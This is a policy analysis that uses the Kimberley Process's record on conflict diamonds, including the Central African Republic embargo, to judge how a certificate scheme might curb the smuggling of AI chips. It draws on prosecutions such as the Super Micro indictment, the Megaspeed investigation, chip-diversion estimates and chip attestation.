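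In March 2013 Séléka, a coalition of rebel groups, captured the capital of the Central African Republic. Two months later the Kimberley Process suspended the country, so it could no longer legally export rough diamonds. *A Blunt Tool for a Delicate Task* (Beevor, 2024), a study for the Global Initiative Against Transnational Organized Crime (GI-TOC), puts the country's legal exports at 365,917 carats in 2012. They were 10,653 carats in 2016, when the scheme allowed a few districts in the south-west to start exporting again, and 118,044 in 2022, about a third of the 2012 volume. Africa Confidential's *Diamonds fund rebels* (2014) gives a slightly higher figure for 2012 of 371,000 carats, worth $62.1 million.

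A study published by LandLinks, a website about US-funded work on land and resources, cites an official American estimate that the country still produced 330,000 carats in 2017. It legally exported only 11,526 carats the next year. Some stones may have stayed in dealers' safes, but smugglers must have taken most of the rest. Beevor reports estimates that they took out diamonds worth $183 million to $240 million between 2016 and 2020, or $37 million to $48 million a year. That is not far below the country's legal exports before the war.

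One of the experts Beevor interviewed thought that 10 to 20 percent of the country's diamonds were already being smuggled out before 2013. The International Peace Information Service (IPIS), a research group in Antwerp, had put the share at about 30 percent, according to Gridneff of Bloomberg News. During the embargo the share reached as much as 95 percent, according to *Failed embargo, new crises* (2025), the trade publication Rough & Polished's summary of a later IPIS report.

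The war caused some of this collapse in legal trade, and the country would probably have exported much less even without the embargo. Miners may dig for months without finding a diamond, so they need someone to pay for food, fuel and pumps. Many of these financiers were Muslim traders, who fled to Cameroon from the militias that rose up against Séléka. Beevor describes how the embargo then weakened the buying houses that remained.

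The Kimberley Process also made legal exports very slow after they reopened. Engineering News' *CAR struggling to resume diamond exports, tax revenue lags* reports that in 2018 the Central African Republic's mines minister complained that paperwork was holding up shipments for three to six months. A buying house with little cash can't wait that long to be paid. In 2019 the scheme relaxed its rules and let the country export diamonds before monitors had checked photographs of the parcels. One former monitor told Beevor that the photographs were often too poor to use and arrived months late.

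The embargo banned exports but not purchases, so the country's biggest buying houses kept buying and waited for the ban to end. Global Witness' *A Game of Stones*, an investigation by a campaign group, reports that one of them, Sodiam, had 70,845 carats in stock by September 2015. According to its own audit, about 6,400 carats came from the east, where Séléka's successors controlled many of the mines. Sodiam denied ever buying conflict diamonds. An export ban has little effect on a rebel who can sell to a local dealer willing and able to hold the diamonds until it ends.

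Armed groups also adapted by taxing miners, traders and aircraft. Mining increased around the eastern town of Sam Ouandja as they tried to raise more money. They also turned to gold, which miners can sell in any village and has no certification scheme like Kimberley's. GI-TOC's *The challenge of tackling illicit economies with international sanctions regimes* quotes a former UN investigator who thought that the total money going to armed groups had probably not fallen, only shifted to gold. Roadblocks brought in more money, from lorries carrying any kind of cargo.

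The embargo had some effect. Rough & Polished reports that diamonds became a smaller source of money for armed groups, largely because of the move into gold, which the embargo had hastened, and an offensive by the army and Wagner, a Russian mercenary group. But the embargo did not disarm the groups, which could tax gold instead.

In November 2024 the members lifted the rest of the embargo at their plenary in Dubai, although rebels still controlled mines in the north-east. IPIS's *Kimberley Process lifts conflict diamonds embargo on the Central African Republic* says Russia first put the idea on the agenda while chairing the scheme in 2020 and 2021, and the United Arab Emirates pressed hard for it as chair in 2024. IPIS isn't neutral, since it belongs to the civil society coalition that opposed how the members made this decision, but it has followed these mines for years. It expects this to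 have been the scheme's last embargo.

Ending the ban did not bring every diamond back into legal trade. In January 2025, weeks after it ended, a 177-carat diamond disappeared. *Captured Riches* (Behalal, De Koning and Dukhan, 2025) reports that a licensed South African dealer had agreed to pay $5 million for it, but that the deal collapsed after Wagner's local leader intervened. There is no record of the stone being exported legally.

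### The price of an uncertified stone

Several sources agree that the Central African Republic's diamonds sold at a discount, but a sound figure for it is hard to find. Rough & Polished says that traders deducted "risk premiums" and that many miners sold stones for a fraction of their value. GI-TOC found that both legal and illegal buyers offered miners less. A trader told Global Witness's investigators, who were posing as a foreign buyer, that smugglers went to the rebel side because diamonds were "much cheaper" there.

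None of them gives a percentage, and the embargo was not the only thing that lowered prices. One Séléka commander, who called himself General Nama, took over a diamond office in the south-west and paid miners a small part of what their stones were worth, because they were too afraid of his armed men to argue.

The United Nations (2014) estimate of diamond smuggling probably can't show what smugglers paid. The panel of experts estimated that smugglers had taken out 140,000 carats, worth $24 million, since the suspension. That is $171 a carat, close to the 2012 average of $167 for legal exports, so the panel probably just valued the smuggled stones at the old legal price.

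The second compares legal exports before and after. In 2022 the country exported 118,044 carats for almost $14 million, or about $119 a carat, which is 29 percent less per carat than in 2012. But only the south-west could export legally in 2022, the world price had changed since 2012, and dealers may have kept their best stones for smuggling. The drop in price could be mostly due to a difference in the stones.

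Before the embargo, Gridneff reports, the Central African Republic taxed diamonds at 12 percent, and IPIS blamed this tax for the 30 percent or so of output that was smuggled to Cameroon and Sudan. Smuggling to avoid a 12 percent tax makes sense only if it costs less than 12 percent of a stone's value. It probably cost more during the embargo, when foreign buyers were watching for Central African stones, but smugglers already had cheap routes and contacts.

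Some miners got a better price from smugglers than from legal buyers. LandLinks found that they had become reluctant to accept their financiers' offers because they knew the "real" price that smugglers paid. Beevor explains that smugglers can afford to offer more because they buy the diamond after it is mined and have not paid for months of food and fuel. So the embargo may have lowered all prices in the country without making the illegal price lower than the legal one.

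A discount of 10 to 30 percent would fit this limited evidence, but that is only a guess. A discount that size would have hurt people who were already very poor, but they kept digging.

### Venezuela, Côte d'Ivoire and the Republic of Congo

In 2004 the scheme suspended the Republic of Congo, which had regularly issued certificates for diamonds smuggled in from the Democratic Republic of the Congo and the Central African Republic. It readmitted the country three years later. Suspension is a sensible penalty for a transit country, because its certificate is the main thing it has to sell, but smugglers could take their stones to another neighbouring country instead.

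In Côte d'Ivoire, rebels held the diamond fields in the north, and the UN Security Council banned the country's rough diamonds from late 2005 until 2014. In 2006 the UN reported that Ghana had been certifying Ivorian stones. *From Conflict to Illicit* (Obale 2016) recounts that the Kimberley Process gave Ghana three months to tighten its controls and allowed it to export during that time only with outside experts watching. Members then sent regular follow-up missions. This may be the scheme's best use of the threat of exclusion, because Ghana, unlike the Ivorian rebels, had a legal trade to lose.

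Beevor writes that from 2005 Venezuela habitually failed to issue certificates, and that smugglers took most of its diamonds to Guyana. The Kimberley Process never suspended Venezuela, partly because no rebels were involved, but the government withdrew in 2008 over the controversy.

### How smuggled stones got certificates

In early 2016 officials intercepted a forged Cameroonian certificate for 4,523 carats of diamonds. Cameroon had been producing only about 3,000 carats a year, so the size of the shipment was suspicious. Obale, who visited the border area for the campaign group Partnership Africa Canada, thought such shipments showed how many diamonds were coming across from the Central African Republic.

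Smugglers could sometimes get valid papers instead of forging them. In the border town of Kentzou, a trader told Obale's team that the regional Kimberley official could supply valid papers for his stones. The trader also had a booklet in which buyers could declare that their diamonds came from a particular Cameroonian mine. Cameroon's licensed buying houses asked for no other proof of origin. Once a buying house had bought a stone, the stone counted as Cameroonian and the government could certify it. Smugglers called this "naturalising" the diamonds, according to Global Witness. Such a certificate passes the usual checks at import because only the stated origin is false.

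Cameroon's certificates were expensive, however, because the country charged an export tax of 24.5 percent. Many smugglers therefore took diamonds without papers to countries with lower taxes. Côte d'Ivoire charged 3 percent, and one trader asked Obale why a buying house with a branch there would pay eight times as much tax in Cameroon.

Others went to Dubai, where, Beevor reports, illicit sorting offices mix smuggled diamonds with legal ones in parcels of "mixed origin". For a time, some dealers there also sold forged certificates. Traders in hubs can declare a higher value when a parcel leaves than when it arrived, often to move profits to a place with low taxes. This weakens one of the few useful checks on a parcel, its value per carat, because an official in Antwerp can no longer tell whether an odd price comes from a false origin or from profit shifting. Once smuggled stones are polished,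 usually in India, the scheme no longer covers them.

The authorities do sometimes catch a shipment. In May 2014 Belgium seized 6,634 carats that had travelled through Kinshasa and Dubai to an Antwerp company called Kardiam. The certificates gave the Democratic Republic of the Congo as the country of origin. The UN's experts believed that some of the stones came from rebel areas of the Central African Republic, where Kardiam's sister company, Badica, had been buying. Badica denied it, but the UN sanctioned both firms in 2015 and did not lift the sanctions on Badica until 2021. In the Kimberley Process' *Administrative Decision on ensuring that diamonds from the Central African Republic* (2014), members noted "with concern" that diamonds from the country had turned up in international shipments despite the embargo.

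Diamonds from the Central African Republic could easily go unnoticed in a trade this large. The country's legal exports for all of 2012 equaled about a third of one percent of the rough diamonds that India imported in 2025.

### Marange and the departure of Global Witness

Some of the scheme's worst problems involved certified diamonds rather than smuggled ones. In 2008 Zimbabwe's army took over the Marange diamond fields from informal miners. Human Rights Watch counted at least 107 deaths, and other sources more than 200. Soldiers beat and tortured people, then forced adults and children to mine. The diamonds still left Zimbabwe with valid certificates because they funded a government, not rebels.

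Human Rights Watch called for Zimbabwe's suspension. Instead, the members agreed on a reform plan with the government in 2009 that left the army in control of the diamond fields. In November 2011 they accepted another deal that let the exports continue. Global Witness, which had done as much as anyone to create the Kimberley Process, gave up its place as an observer the following month.

The Kimberley Process lost credibility over Marange, though it did not strictly break its own rules. An embargo can exclude only what its members have agreed to exclude, and they are unlikely to vote for a definition that might one day apply to them.

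### What it took to exclude Russian diamonds

Russia, a member of the Kimberley Process, mines about a third of the world's diamonds by volume. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the G7 countries and the EU wanted to cut off its income from diamonds. They used their own sanctions laws because Russia could veto any decision in the Kimberley Process.

The United States banned imports of Russian diamonds within weeks of the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, but a stone mined in Siberia and polished in India counted as Indian. The Kimberley Process covers only rough diamonds, so to close this gap, governments had to track stones through polishing as well. From March 2024 the EU and the United States banned Russian diamonds of one carat or more even if they were polished in another country, and in September they lowered the minimum size to half a carat.

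Importers then had to show where a stone had been mined, but the certificate for a mixed parcel doesn't include that information. From March 2025 the EU refused rough-diamond certificates marked only "mixed origin".

IPIS says these sanctions have led the industry to make real progress in tracing stones, but it also points out a new loophole. The Central African Republic should export many more diamonds now that the embargo on its diamonds has been lifted, so a sudden rise would no longer look suspicious. Russia could in theory send its own stones there and have them certified as Central African.

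India and the United Arab Emirates have not joined the G7's ban on Russian diamonds, so Russia can still sell to the world's largest polishing industry and one of its largest trading hubs. The ban has made Russian diamonds harder to sell in G7 countries, which may well reduce Russia's earnings. But it can't restrict Russia's sales as much as the nearly universal Kimberley Process could restrict the Central African Republic's, and even the Kimberley Process did not stop that country's diamond trade.

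### Excluded sellers and excluded buyers

A ban on diamonds from outside the scheme reduces what an excluded seller earns, whereas a ban on chips for outsiders would increase what an excluded buyer pays. A seller who accepts a discount of d keeps 1 − d of the normal income, while a buyer with a fixed budget who pays a mark-up of m gets 1/(1 + m) of the normal number of chips. The proportional losses are equal when m = d/(1 − d), so a 30 percent discount on diamonds is equivalent to a mark-up of about 43 percent on chips.

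A miner in the Central African Republic who gets 30 percent less for a diamond may well keep digging, because the alternative is mining gold or having no income at all. Traders can also pass their losses on to miners, who have the least power to refuse. A government or company that wants smuggled chips can't pass the higher price on to anyone, but it may have plenty of money, and it can cut other spending to pay for them as long as smugglers have chips to sell.

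A chip ban would have an advantage over the Kimberley Process in controlling supply. Tens of thousands of people dig for diamonds in countries where the state barely functions, and no embargo can stop them. Kimberley members control the market but not the mines. A chip scheme would include the factories, while the excluded buyer would be outside it. An outsider's attempt to buy a large share of the world's chips would also be harder to overlook than a few hundred thousand carats of diamonds among a hundred million.

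But the certificate would do less. A diamond smuggler has to bring stones into a member country, where an official will ask for a certificate, so smugglers went to the trouble of forging papers and bribing officials. A chip smuggler has to get servers out of a member country to a buyer in a non-member country, where customs officers have no reason to ask for a certificate or send back a receipt. Members could not catch these chips by inspecting imports, so they would have to notice that chips were missing from a member's data centre.

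## How do AI chips reach buyers who are barred from them?

AI chips that reach barred buyers are usually first sold legally, with ordinary invoices and shipping papers. At some point the papers stop matching the chips, and a certificate scheme would have to detect when that happens.

Most public evidence comes from American criminal cases. According to the Department of Justice (2026), the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations by mid-November 2026 over the alleged smuggling of billions of dollars' worth of chips. Some defendants have pleaded guilty, but the details below are allegations except where a defendant has admitted them.

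### Where the papers stop matching the chips

The paperwork can be false from the first sale. Prosecutors in Tampa, Florida, allege that a company called Janford Realtor posed as the buyer of chips that were going to China. Janford had never completed a property deal, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). An export certificate would have listed Janford as the buyer unless an official had looked into the company first.

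Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, suggest comparing a buyer's stated use for the chips with its known line of business. That check might well have exposed an estate agent, but they rate its effectiveness as low, and a smuggler could easily invent a more plausible business. They rate searching company filings for hidden owners as medium. Both checks can stop a sale, but they don't show where the chips go afterwards.

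Export papers can also be accurate when the chips leave and become false once the chips are diverted from a third country. In a Los Angeles case, the shipments were labelled for Malaysia or Singapore, and EconoTimes reports that their documents appeared valid on departure. Neither destination required a licence at the time. A Kimberley-style scheme has a good chance of exposing the diversion if chips like these never reach Malaysian customs, because the exporting government won't get a receipt. But if the chips clear customs in Malaysia and leave again a month later, the government will already have a genuine receipt, so checking for a missing one won't reveal the diversion.

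Other governments have begun to prosecute this trade. In August 2026, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, indicted nine people. The prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers with Nvidia's B300 chips entered China.

Some smugglers disguise the chips as other goods. Prosecutors in Houston allege that workers at an American warehouse replaced Nvidia's markings with labels for "SANDKYAN", a brand that does not exist. A customs officer who doesn't recognise the goods as AI chips has no reason to ask for a certificate. A rough diamond is harder to disguise than a server with restricted chips, which looks much like a server without them.

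Resale in smaller lots leaves fewer traces. According to Avellar and Grunewald, a few major distributors, such as TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, sell mostly through a much larger number of small resellers around the world. A reseller can split one order among several buyers, and the original export record is then of little use for locating any particular server. None of the prosecutions described here is mainly about this kind of resale, which may be rare or just hard to prove.

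American law gives sellers only limited responsibility for these later sales. Nvidia and the server makers are liable for a reseller's diversion only if they had "knowledge" that the reseller intended it. If they see warning signs, they must ask questions, and they may not deliberately avoid finding out. The foreign reseller is also liable, but American investigators may need to see its records and inspect its premises to prove a case.

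Avellar and Grunewald therefore think it impractical to trace the paperwork through every resale unless governments formally cooperate. They would use document checks mainly to confirm that American companies and their foreign subsidiaries are not selling directly to barred customers. A certificate scheme would be one way for governments to cooperate. It would at least give Malaysia a record that American investigators could request, although the record would not include sales between Malaysian companies unless members also registered domestic sales.

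Finally, a barred customer can use chips that stay at the destination listed in their shipping papers. The customer may rent them over the internet or secretly control the company that runs them. Customs officers can't discover either arrangement by checking a shipment, because the shipment matches its papers.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, bought billions of dollars' worth of AI chips, and American officials suspect that it helped move Nvidia chips to China. The company denies this, and nobody has proved it in court. Its case dominated the hearings at which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified to Congress in December 2026.

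McGuire, citing the *New York Times*, reports that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a holding company owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese businesswoman, transferred it to a newly registered Singapore firm. The transfer came about three weeks after the Commerce Department extended its licence rule to Chinese-headquartered companies abroad. Huang later appears in official records as Megaspeed's chief executive.

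Megaspeed had no customers at that point and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash, enough for perhaps 15 or 20 servers. But after Alibaba, the Chinese internet company, committed to being its main customer, Megaspeed obtained billions of dollars in financing. Suppliers could ship to it without a licence because on paper it was a Singapore company.

The dates are suspicious, but they don't show who controlled Megaspeed after the transfer. A certificate issued in 2023 would have named a real company at a real address in Singapore, and Singapore's customs could truthfully have confirmed that the servers arrived.

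The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024, after its monitoring detected suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed. The next month, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police and interviewed Alice Huang. The Department of Justice then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

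Nvidia complains that it never received a formal warning. BIS can notify a company by "is informed" letter that it needs a licence to ship to a particular customer. Nvidia says that no such letter covered Megaspeed when it voluntarily stopped selling to the company, according to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026). The Senate Banking Committee's chairman has since asked the Commerce Department to preserve its records and list every such letter it has issued since January 2025.

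On 23 November 2026, about 17 months after the visit to Megaspeed, the Commerce Department added the company and six others in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist. Suppliers now need a licence to send them anything that US export rules cover, and should expect a refusal. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the official reason was a "significant risk" of diversion, not a finding that it had happened.

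One of the seven, Apex Enterprise Solutions, is reportedly a subsidiary of Alibaba. Alibaba says Apex has never diverted restricted chips and that it will use every legal means to protect its reputation. Megaspeed maintains it did "lawful business", according to The Straits Times' *US blacklists S'pore-based chip firm Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

On 1 December, Jensen Huang told House investigators in writing that, to the best of his knowledge, Megaspeed had not diverted chips to China. His written statement for the Senate hearing on 3 December was narrower: "I did not believe Megaspeed was diverting chips to China." Hanson (2026), in *Jensen Huang shifts Megaspeed defense ahead of Senate testimony*, notes that a later finding of diversion would not necessarily contradict the Senate statement.

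Between the two statements, House members questioned Huang for more than 11 hours. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the Foreign Affairs Committee, said afterwards that Huang had admitted under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said publicly at the Senate hearing that he believed people were smuggling computers containing Nvidia chips. He maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls. None of this establishes what Megaspeed did.

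Huang's testimony about records matters more for a certificate scheme than his personal relationship with Alice Huang, which has taken up much of the press coverage. The committee's Republican majority said that he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, what checks it had made on the company or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. Alice Huang is not a relative of his. US officials suspect her of ties to Chinese intelligence, which China denies.

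Huang may not have known the figures offhand, and Nvidia presumably has records of its own sales, but it may not have complete records of what Megaspeed bought from other sellers. With numbered certificates and receipts, Singapore could have added up Megaspeed's declared imports from every seller. That would have answered a question congressional investigators were still asking in December 2026, but it would not have shown whether the chips later went to China or stayed in South-East Asia and were used by Chinese customers.

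### The Super Micro indictment

In March 2026, prosecutors filed an indictment in New York against three men linked to Super Micro (also called Supermicro), an American server maker, in a case about servers that were physically exported. The defendants were Wally Liaw, a co-founder and senior vice-president; Steven Chang, who managed the company's Taiwan office; and Willy Sun, an outside broker.

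Prosecutors allege that Liaw and Chang directed executives at a South-East Asian company, which the indictment calls only "Company-1", to order servers as though for the company's own use. The company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from Super Micro between 2024 and 2025, according to the Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*. At least $510 million worth allegedly went on to China between late April and mid-May 2025. The servers contained H100, H200 and B200 chips, and nobody involved had a licence to send them there.

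Many of the servers began in the United States and went first to Super Micro's facilities in Taiwan, then to Company-1. A shipping firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes for the trip to China. If each border had required a certificate, the American one could have accurately named Taiwan as the destination, the Taiwanese one could have accurately named Company-1's country, and both governments could have received genuine receipts. Only the shipment into China would have lacked a certificate.

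Super Micro's compliance staff became suspicious as the orders grew, put shipments on hold and began audits. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the court papers, describes how Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to get the holds removed. Chang is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and helping to produce false leases that made Company-1 appear to have enough data-centre space for everything it was buying.

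In an August 2025 audit, Super Micro's team recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors say that the real ones had already gone to China and that the defendants had staged thousands of non-working replicas in their place. The replicas were allegedly made to show the serial numbers an auditor would look for.

Prosecutors allege that Sun and others used the same trick on US government inspectors in December 2025. According to prosecutors, surveillance cameras recorded the group putting serial-number stickers on replicas the day before the inspection. Sun then allegedly answered questions while pretending to be an assistant at the buyer's law firm.

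Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026, according to the court docket cited in Freifeld's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States, according to an AsiaOne article of the same title (2026). His plea agreement requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony on request.

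The plea establishes Sun's guilt on those counts, but it doesn't prove the allegations against Liaw or Chang or confirm every figure in the indictment. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. EconoTimes describes Chang as still at large in Taiwan. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, whose chief executive says the three men deceived the company.

Avellar and Grunewald conclude from the case that inspectors should confirm beforehand who will meet them, look for signs of tampering on labels and test whether the equipment works. They rate on-site inspection as highly effective, though too expensive to use routinely. The Super Micro case suggests that inspections are highly effective only if inspectors take steps like these, and just counting boxes and reading stickers would be much less useful.

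Certificates could still help an honest inspector. Before a visit, inspectors need to know which chips should be there, and BIS's existing records are poorly suited to this because export filings show what sellers have shipped to a buyer over time, not what the buyer has now, and US rules require inventory logs only from certain approved data centres. If certificates listed serial numbers and members recorded later sales, an inspector could arrive with a current list. The inspector would still have to tell a real chip from a replica with the right sticker, and a chip that can prove its identity electronically would help more with that than any paper document.

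### Chinese-owned buyers inside the United States

US licence rules don't cover sales inside the country, even to Chinese-owned companies. The best-known buyer is Aivres, the American affiliate of Inspur, a Chinese server maker on the Entity List.

Aivres had been one of Megaspeed's main suppliers. McGuire suggests it may also have been among the Nvidia customers who reportedly kept supplying Megaspeed after Nvidia's own block in June 2025.

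Aivres may not be the only such seller. In November 2026 CBS News reported that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to other firms in South-East Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). The sales were not necessarily illegal, because until that month an exporter could generally send AI chips to Singapore-owned or Malaysian-owned buyers in those countries without a licence.

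A certificate would help only once the chips left the United States. The exporting authority would have to name the seller on it, and could also be required to name the seller's ultimate owner, which the diamond certificate does not include. An official in Malaysia would then know that a shipment came from a Chinese-owned firm and could ask who was going to use the chips. For chips that stay in an American data centre, the simplest remedy is for the United States to extend its licence rule to domestic sales, which would not require an international scheme.

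### How many chips have been diverted?

The most widely cited estimate of AI chip smuggling to China comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, a 2025 report by Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist for the Center for a New American Security. It puts the number of chips smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because any such estimate requires guessing how many deals went undetected.

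Court cases can provide a rough check. If an eight-chip server costs between $300,000 and $500,000, the $510 million worth of servers that allegedly went to China in spring 2025 would have contained about 8,000 to 14,000 chips. Company-1's total purchases of $2.5 billion would have contained about 40,000 to 67,000 chips. These figures are only illustrative, because the mix of servers is not public and prosecutors have not said how much of the $2.5 billion worth reached China.

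Spread over two years, that is at most 20,000 to 33,000 chips a year through one buyer. China would have needed four to seven buyers of that size to get 140,000 chips in a year. That seems possible, since smugglers have good reason to use several companies and prosecutors are unlikely to have found them all. But the median is still an estimate rather than a count of chips.

The other prosecutions are smaller. One concerns alleged exports of $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips (Quartz, 2026), which would be roughly 5,000 chips at about $30,000 each. The 74 servers in the Keelung indictment would hold about 600 chips at eight per server. The known cases cover only some of the chips that investigators noticed, and some of those cases may fail in court.

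Estimates also differ in what they count. A count of chips that physically reached China would leave out a Malaysian data centre that works for a Chinese company, but an estimate of Chinese companies' computing power would include it. Megaspeed alone could make a large difference, because it reportedly spent several billion dollars, and each $1 billion would have bought 16,000 to 27,000 chips at the same server prices.

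A B300 can do far more work than an H100, so two estimates with the same number of chips may represent very different amounts of computing power. Dollar figures are also an imprecise measure of computing power, because they may include the price of the rest of the server and the smuggler's markup.

The most useful figure, the number of chips that went to China or to Chinese shell companies, is still unknown. McGuire considers establishing it the main purpose of the December hearings, and found Huang's answers evasive. Investigators may be able to reconstruct the figure from the sales records of Nvidia and its customers, together with inspections of data centres in South-East Asia. Certificates would make future sales much easier to count, since each government would already have its part of the record. They would not help count chips sold before the scheme began, unless members also registered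 existing stocks.

### Which routes would a certificate stop?

The illustrative table below assumes that the certificate lists every chip's serial number, that the importing government must send a receipt by a deadline, and that every country on the route is a member except the final destination. It leaves out electronic checks on the chips themselves.

| Route | Example | Effect of a certificate | Reason |
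|---|---|---|---|
| False buyer at the first sale | Janford Realtor, Tampa (alleged) | Hinders | Officials can investigate the buyer before they issue a certificate, but the papers will match the shipment |
| Chips never reach the declared country | Possibly the Los Angeles shipments (alleged) | Catches | The importing government sends no receipt |
| Chips clear customs in a member country, then leave secretly | Super Micro servers (one defendant has pleaded guilty) | Hinders slightly | The receipt is genuine, but inspectors later have a list of serial numbers to look for |
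| Relabelled goods | "SANDKYAN" labels, Houston (alleged) | Misses in most cases | Customs officers see no reason to ask for a certificate unless they open the box |
| Resale in smaller lots | No clear court case | Hinders sales across borders, misses domestic ones | Each new export needs a certificate, but a sale within one country does not |
| Chips stay in place and serve a barred customer | Suspected of Megaspeed, which denies wrongdoing | Misses | The chips are where the certificate puts them |
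| Sale to a Chinese-owned firm in the United States | Aivres (legal) | Misses until the chips are exported | No chips cross a border at the first sale |

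## Could a certificate stay tied to the chips it describes?

A shipment certificate is useful only while someone can match it to the goods. AI chips are easier to identify than rough diamonds because a chip can hold a secret key that proves which chip it is, and a rough stone has nothing comparable. Without that key, matching would probably be harder for chips than for diamonds, since factories make thousands of identical chips, which sit out of sight inside ordinary-looking servers, and a smuggler can relabel both the servers and their boxes. A scheme would also have to keep track of chips for much longer than stones.

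### Chips and stones

| | Rough diamonds | AI chips | Easier to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producers | Large mines and a huge number of small diggers | A few factories and packaging plants | Chips |
| Size and value | $1 million of average stones weighs about two kilograms | $1 million buys two or three servers, each heavier than a person | Chips |
| Identity | Nothing built in | A serial number and, in recent models, a secret key | Chips |
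| Customs codes | Their own codes | Codes that also cover ordinary computers | Stones |
| Splitting | A cutter can turn one stone into several | A dealer can split a batch but not a working chip | Chips |
| Mixing | Hides where each stone came from | Leaves each chip's identity intact | Chips |
| Repair | Not needed | Technicians replace chips and move them between servers | Stones |
| Time under the scheme | Ends at polishing | Could last as long as the chip is useful, probably several years | Stones |

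India's rough diamond imports in 2025 were worth about $520,000 a kilogram on average. An eight-chip server weighs roughly 130 kilograms and costs $300,000 to $500,000, which is less than $4,000 a kilogram. Smugglers can take the chips out of the servers to save weight, but they still have to move far more weight than diamond smugglers do for the same value.

Customs codes are a disadvantage for chips because servers share heading 8471 of the international system with laptops and desktop computers. American exporters also use an export-control number that distinguishes AI chips, but other countries' customs forms don't necessarily require it. Members would need to add their own code, or at least require a declaration that a machine contains AI chips.

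A registry could easily record repairs, because few chips need replacing. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45 percent of them a year. At that rate, the owner of 512 chips would replace two or three a year. But the certificate has to list the chips as well as the servers, or it will be wrong as soon as a technician moves a chip.

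The scheme would also need to keep records for longer than the Kimberley Process, which asks importing members to keep the original certificate accessible for at least three years. That is long enough for a stone that a cutter will soon polish, but many AI chips are still in use after three years.

### How a chip proves its identity

A chip's serial number is weak identification because anyone can print a sticker with the same number. Attestation, a chip's proof of its identity, is much stronger. The manufacturer stores a secret key, which is a long number, inside each chip and publishes or keeps a matching public key. Anyone with the public key can confirm that a signature came from the secret key, but can't feasibly work out the secret key itself.

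To check a chip, an inspector's computer sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its secret key and sends back the signature, which the computer checks against the public key on the manufacturer's list. The random number is new each time, so a recording of an earlier reply is useless.

A non-working replica like those in the Super Micro case could not pass this test, whatever its label. The test would still identify a genuine chip with a false brand name on its case. But someone has to switch the chip on first, and a customs officer can't easily do that with a server in a crate. Officials would have to rely on seals and paperwork at the border and run the electronic test at the factory and the data centre.

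Much of the necessary hardware already exists. CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from an American think tank, notes that companies already use hardware security features to confirm that a chip runs only approved software. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have more security features for attestation than its older Hopper and Ampere chips, according to The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*. The H200 is a Hopper chip, so it might provide weaker proof than newer models.

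Attestation depends on keeping each chip's key secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call this the main security issue, since anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another machine respond in its place. CNAS warns that manufacturers don't usually design commercial security features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip. A government that buys smuggled chips could be such an attacker.

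That is a serious weakness, but the time and money an attack takes also matter. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Burga drafts a rule under which certain chips would qualify for easier export if they had approved security features. One way to qualify is to make the features hard enough to remove that the time or cost of removing them rises with the number of chips. An attack that takes a specialist a week per chip might be worthwhile for a handful of chips but not for 10,000.

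### An illustrative certificate

The illustrative certificate below adapts the Kimberley fields and adds the identity of every chip.

| Kimberley certificate | Chip certificate | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Title and standard statement | The same | Officials can see which rules apply |
| Unique number with country code | The same, plus the number of any certificate it replaces | Officials can trace a batch back to the factory |
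| Resistance to forgery | A digital signature from the issuing authority | Customs software can detect a fake or altered file |
| Issuing authority and its validation | The same | Other members know whom to ask |
| Dates of issue and expiry | The same, with a short period for the journey | A late shipment prompts a query |
| Exporter and importer | The same, plus their ultimate owners and the address where the chips will run | Officials can look for barred owners, and inspectors know where to go |
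| Country of origin | Manufacturer and model | A chip's performance matters more than its origin |
| Weight in carats | Number of chips and their total processing performance | Both totals must still match after a split |
| Value in US dollars | The same | An odd price may point to a false buyer or model |
| Number of parcels | Number of crates and servers | Customs can count the crates without opening them |
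| Customs code | The same, plus a declaration that the goods contain AI chips | The code also covers ordinary computers |
| No equivalent | The identity of each chip and the server that holds it | Inspectors can test the chips against the list |
| Receipt with no fixed deadline | Receipt within ten days | A missing receipt becomes a clear warning |

For a large order, the list of chips would have thousands of entries, so it should be a data file. The certificate could include a hash of the file, which is a short code calculated from its contents. If someone changed a single entry, the file would no longer match the hash.

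Members of a chip scheme should agree on one certificate format from the start, because software in one country has to read the files from another. Kimberley certificates vary, which the World Diamond Council traces to a UN General Assembly resolution of 2000 that asked for a scheme based mainly on national certificates and common minimum standards. Relying on national certificates did help governments agree quickly.

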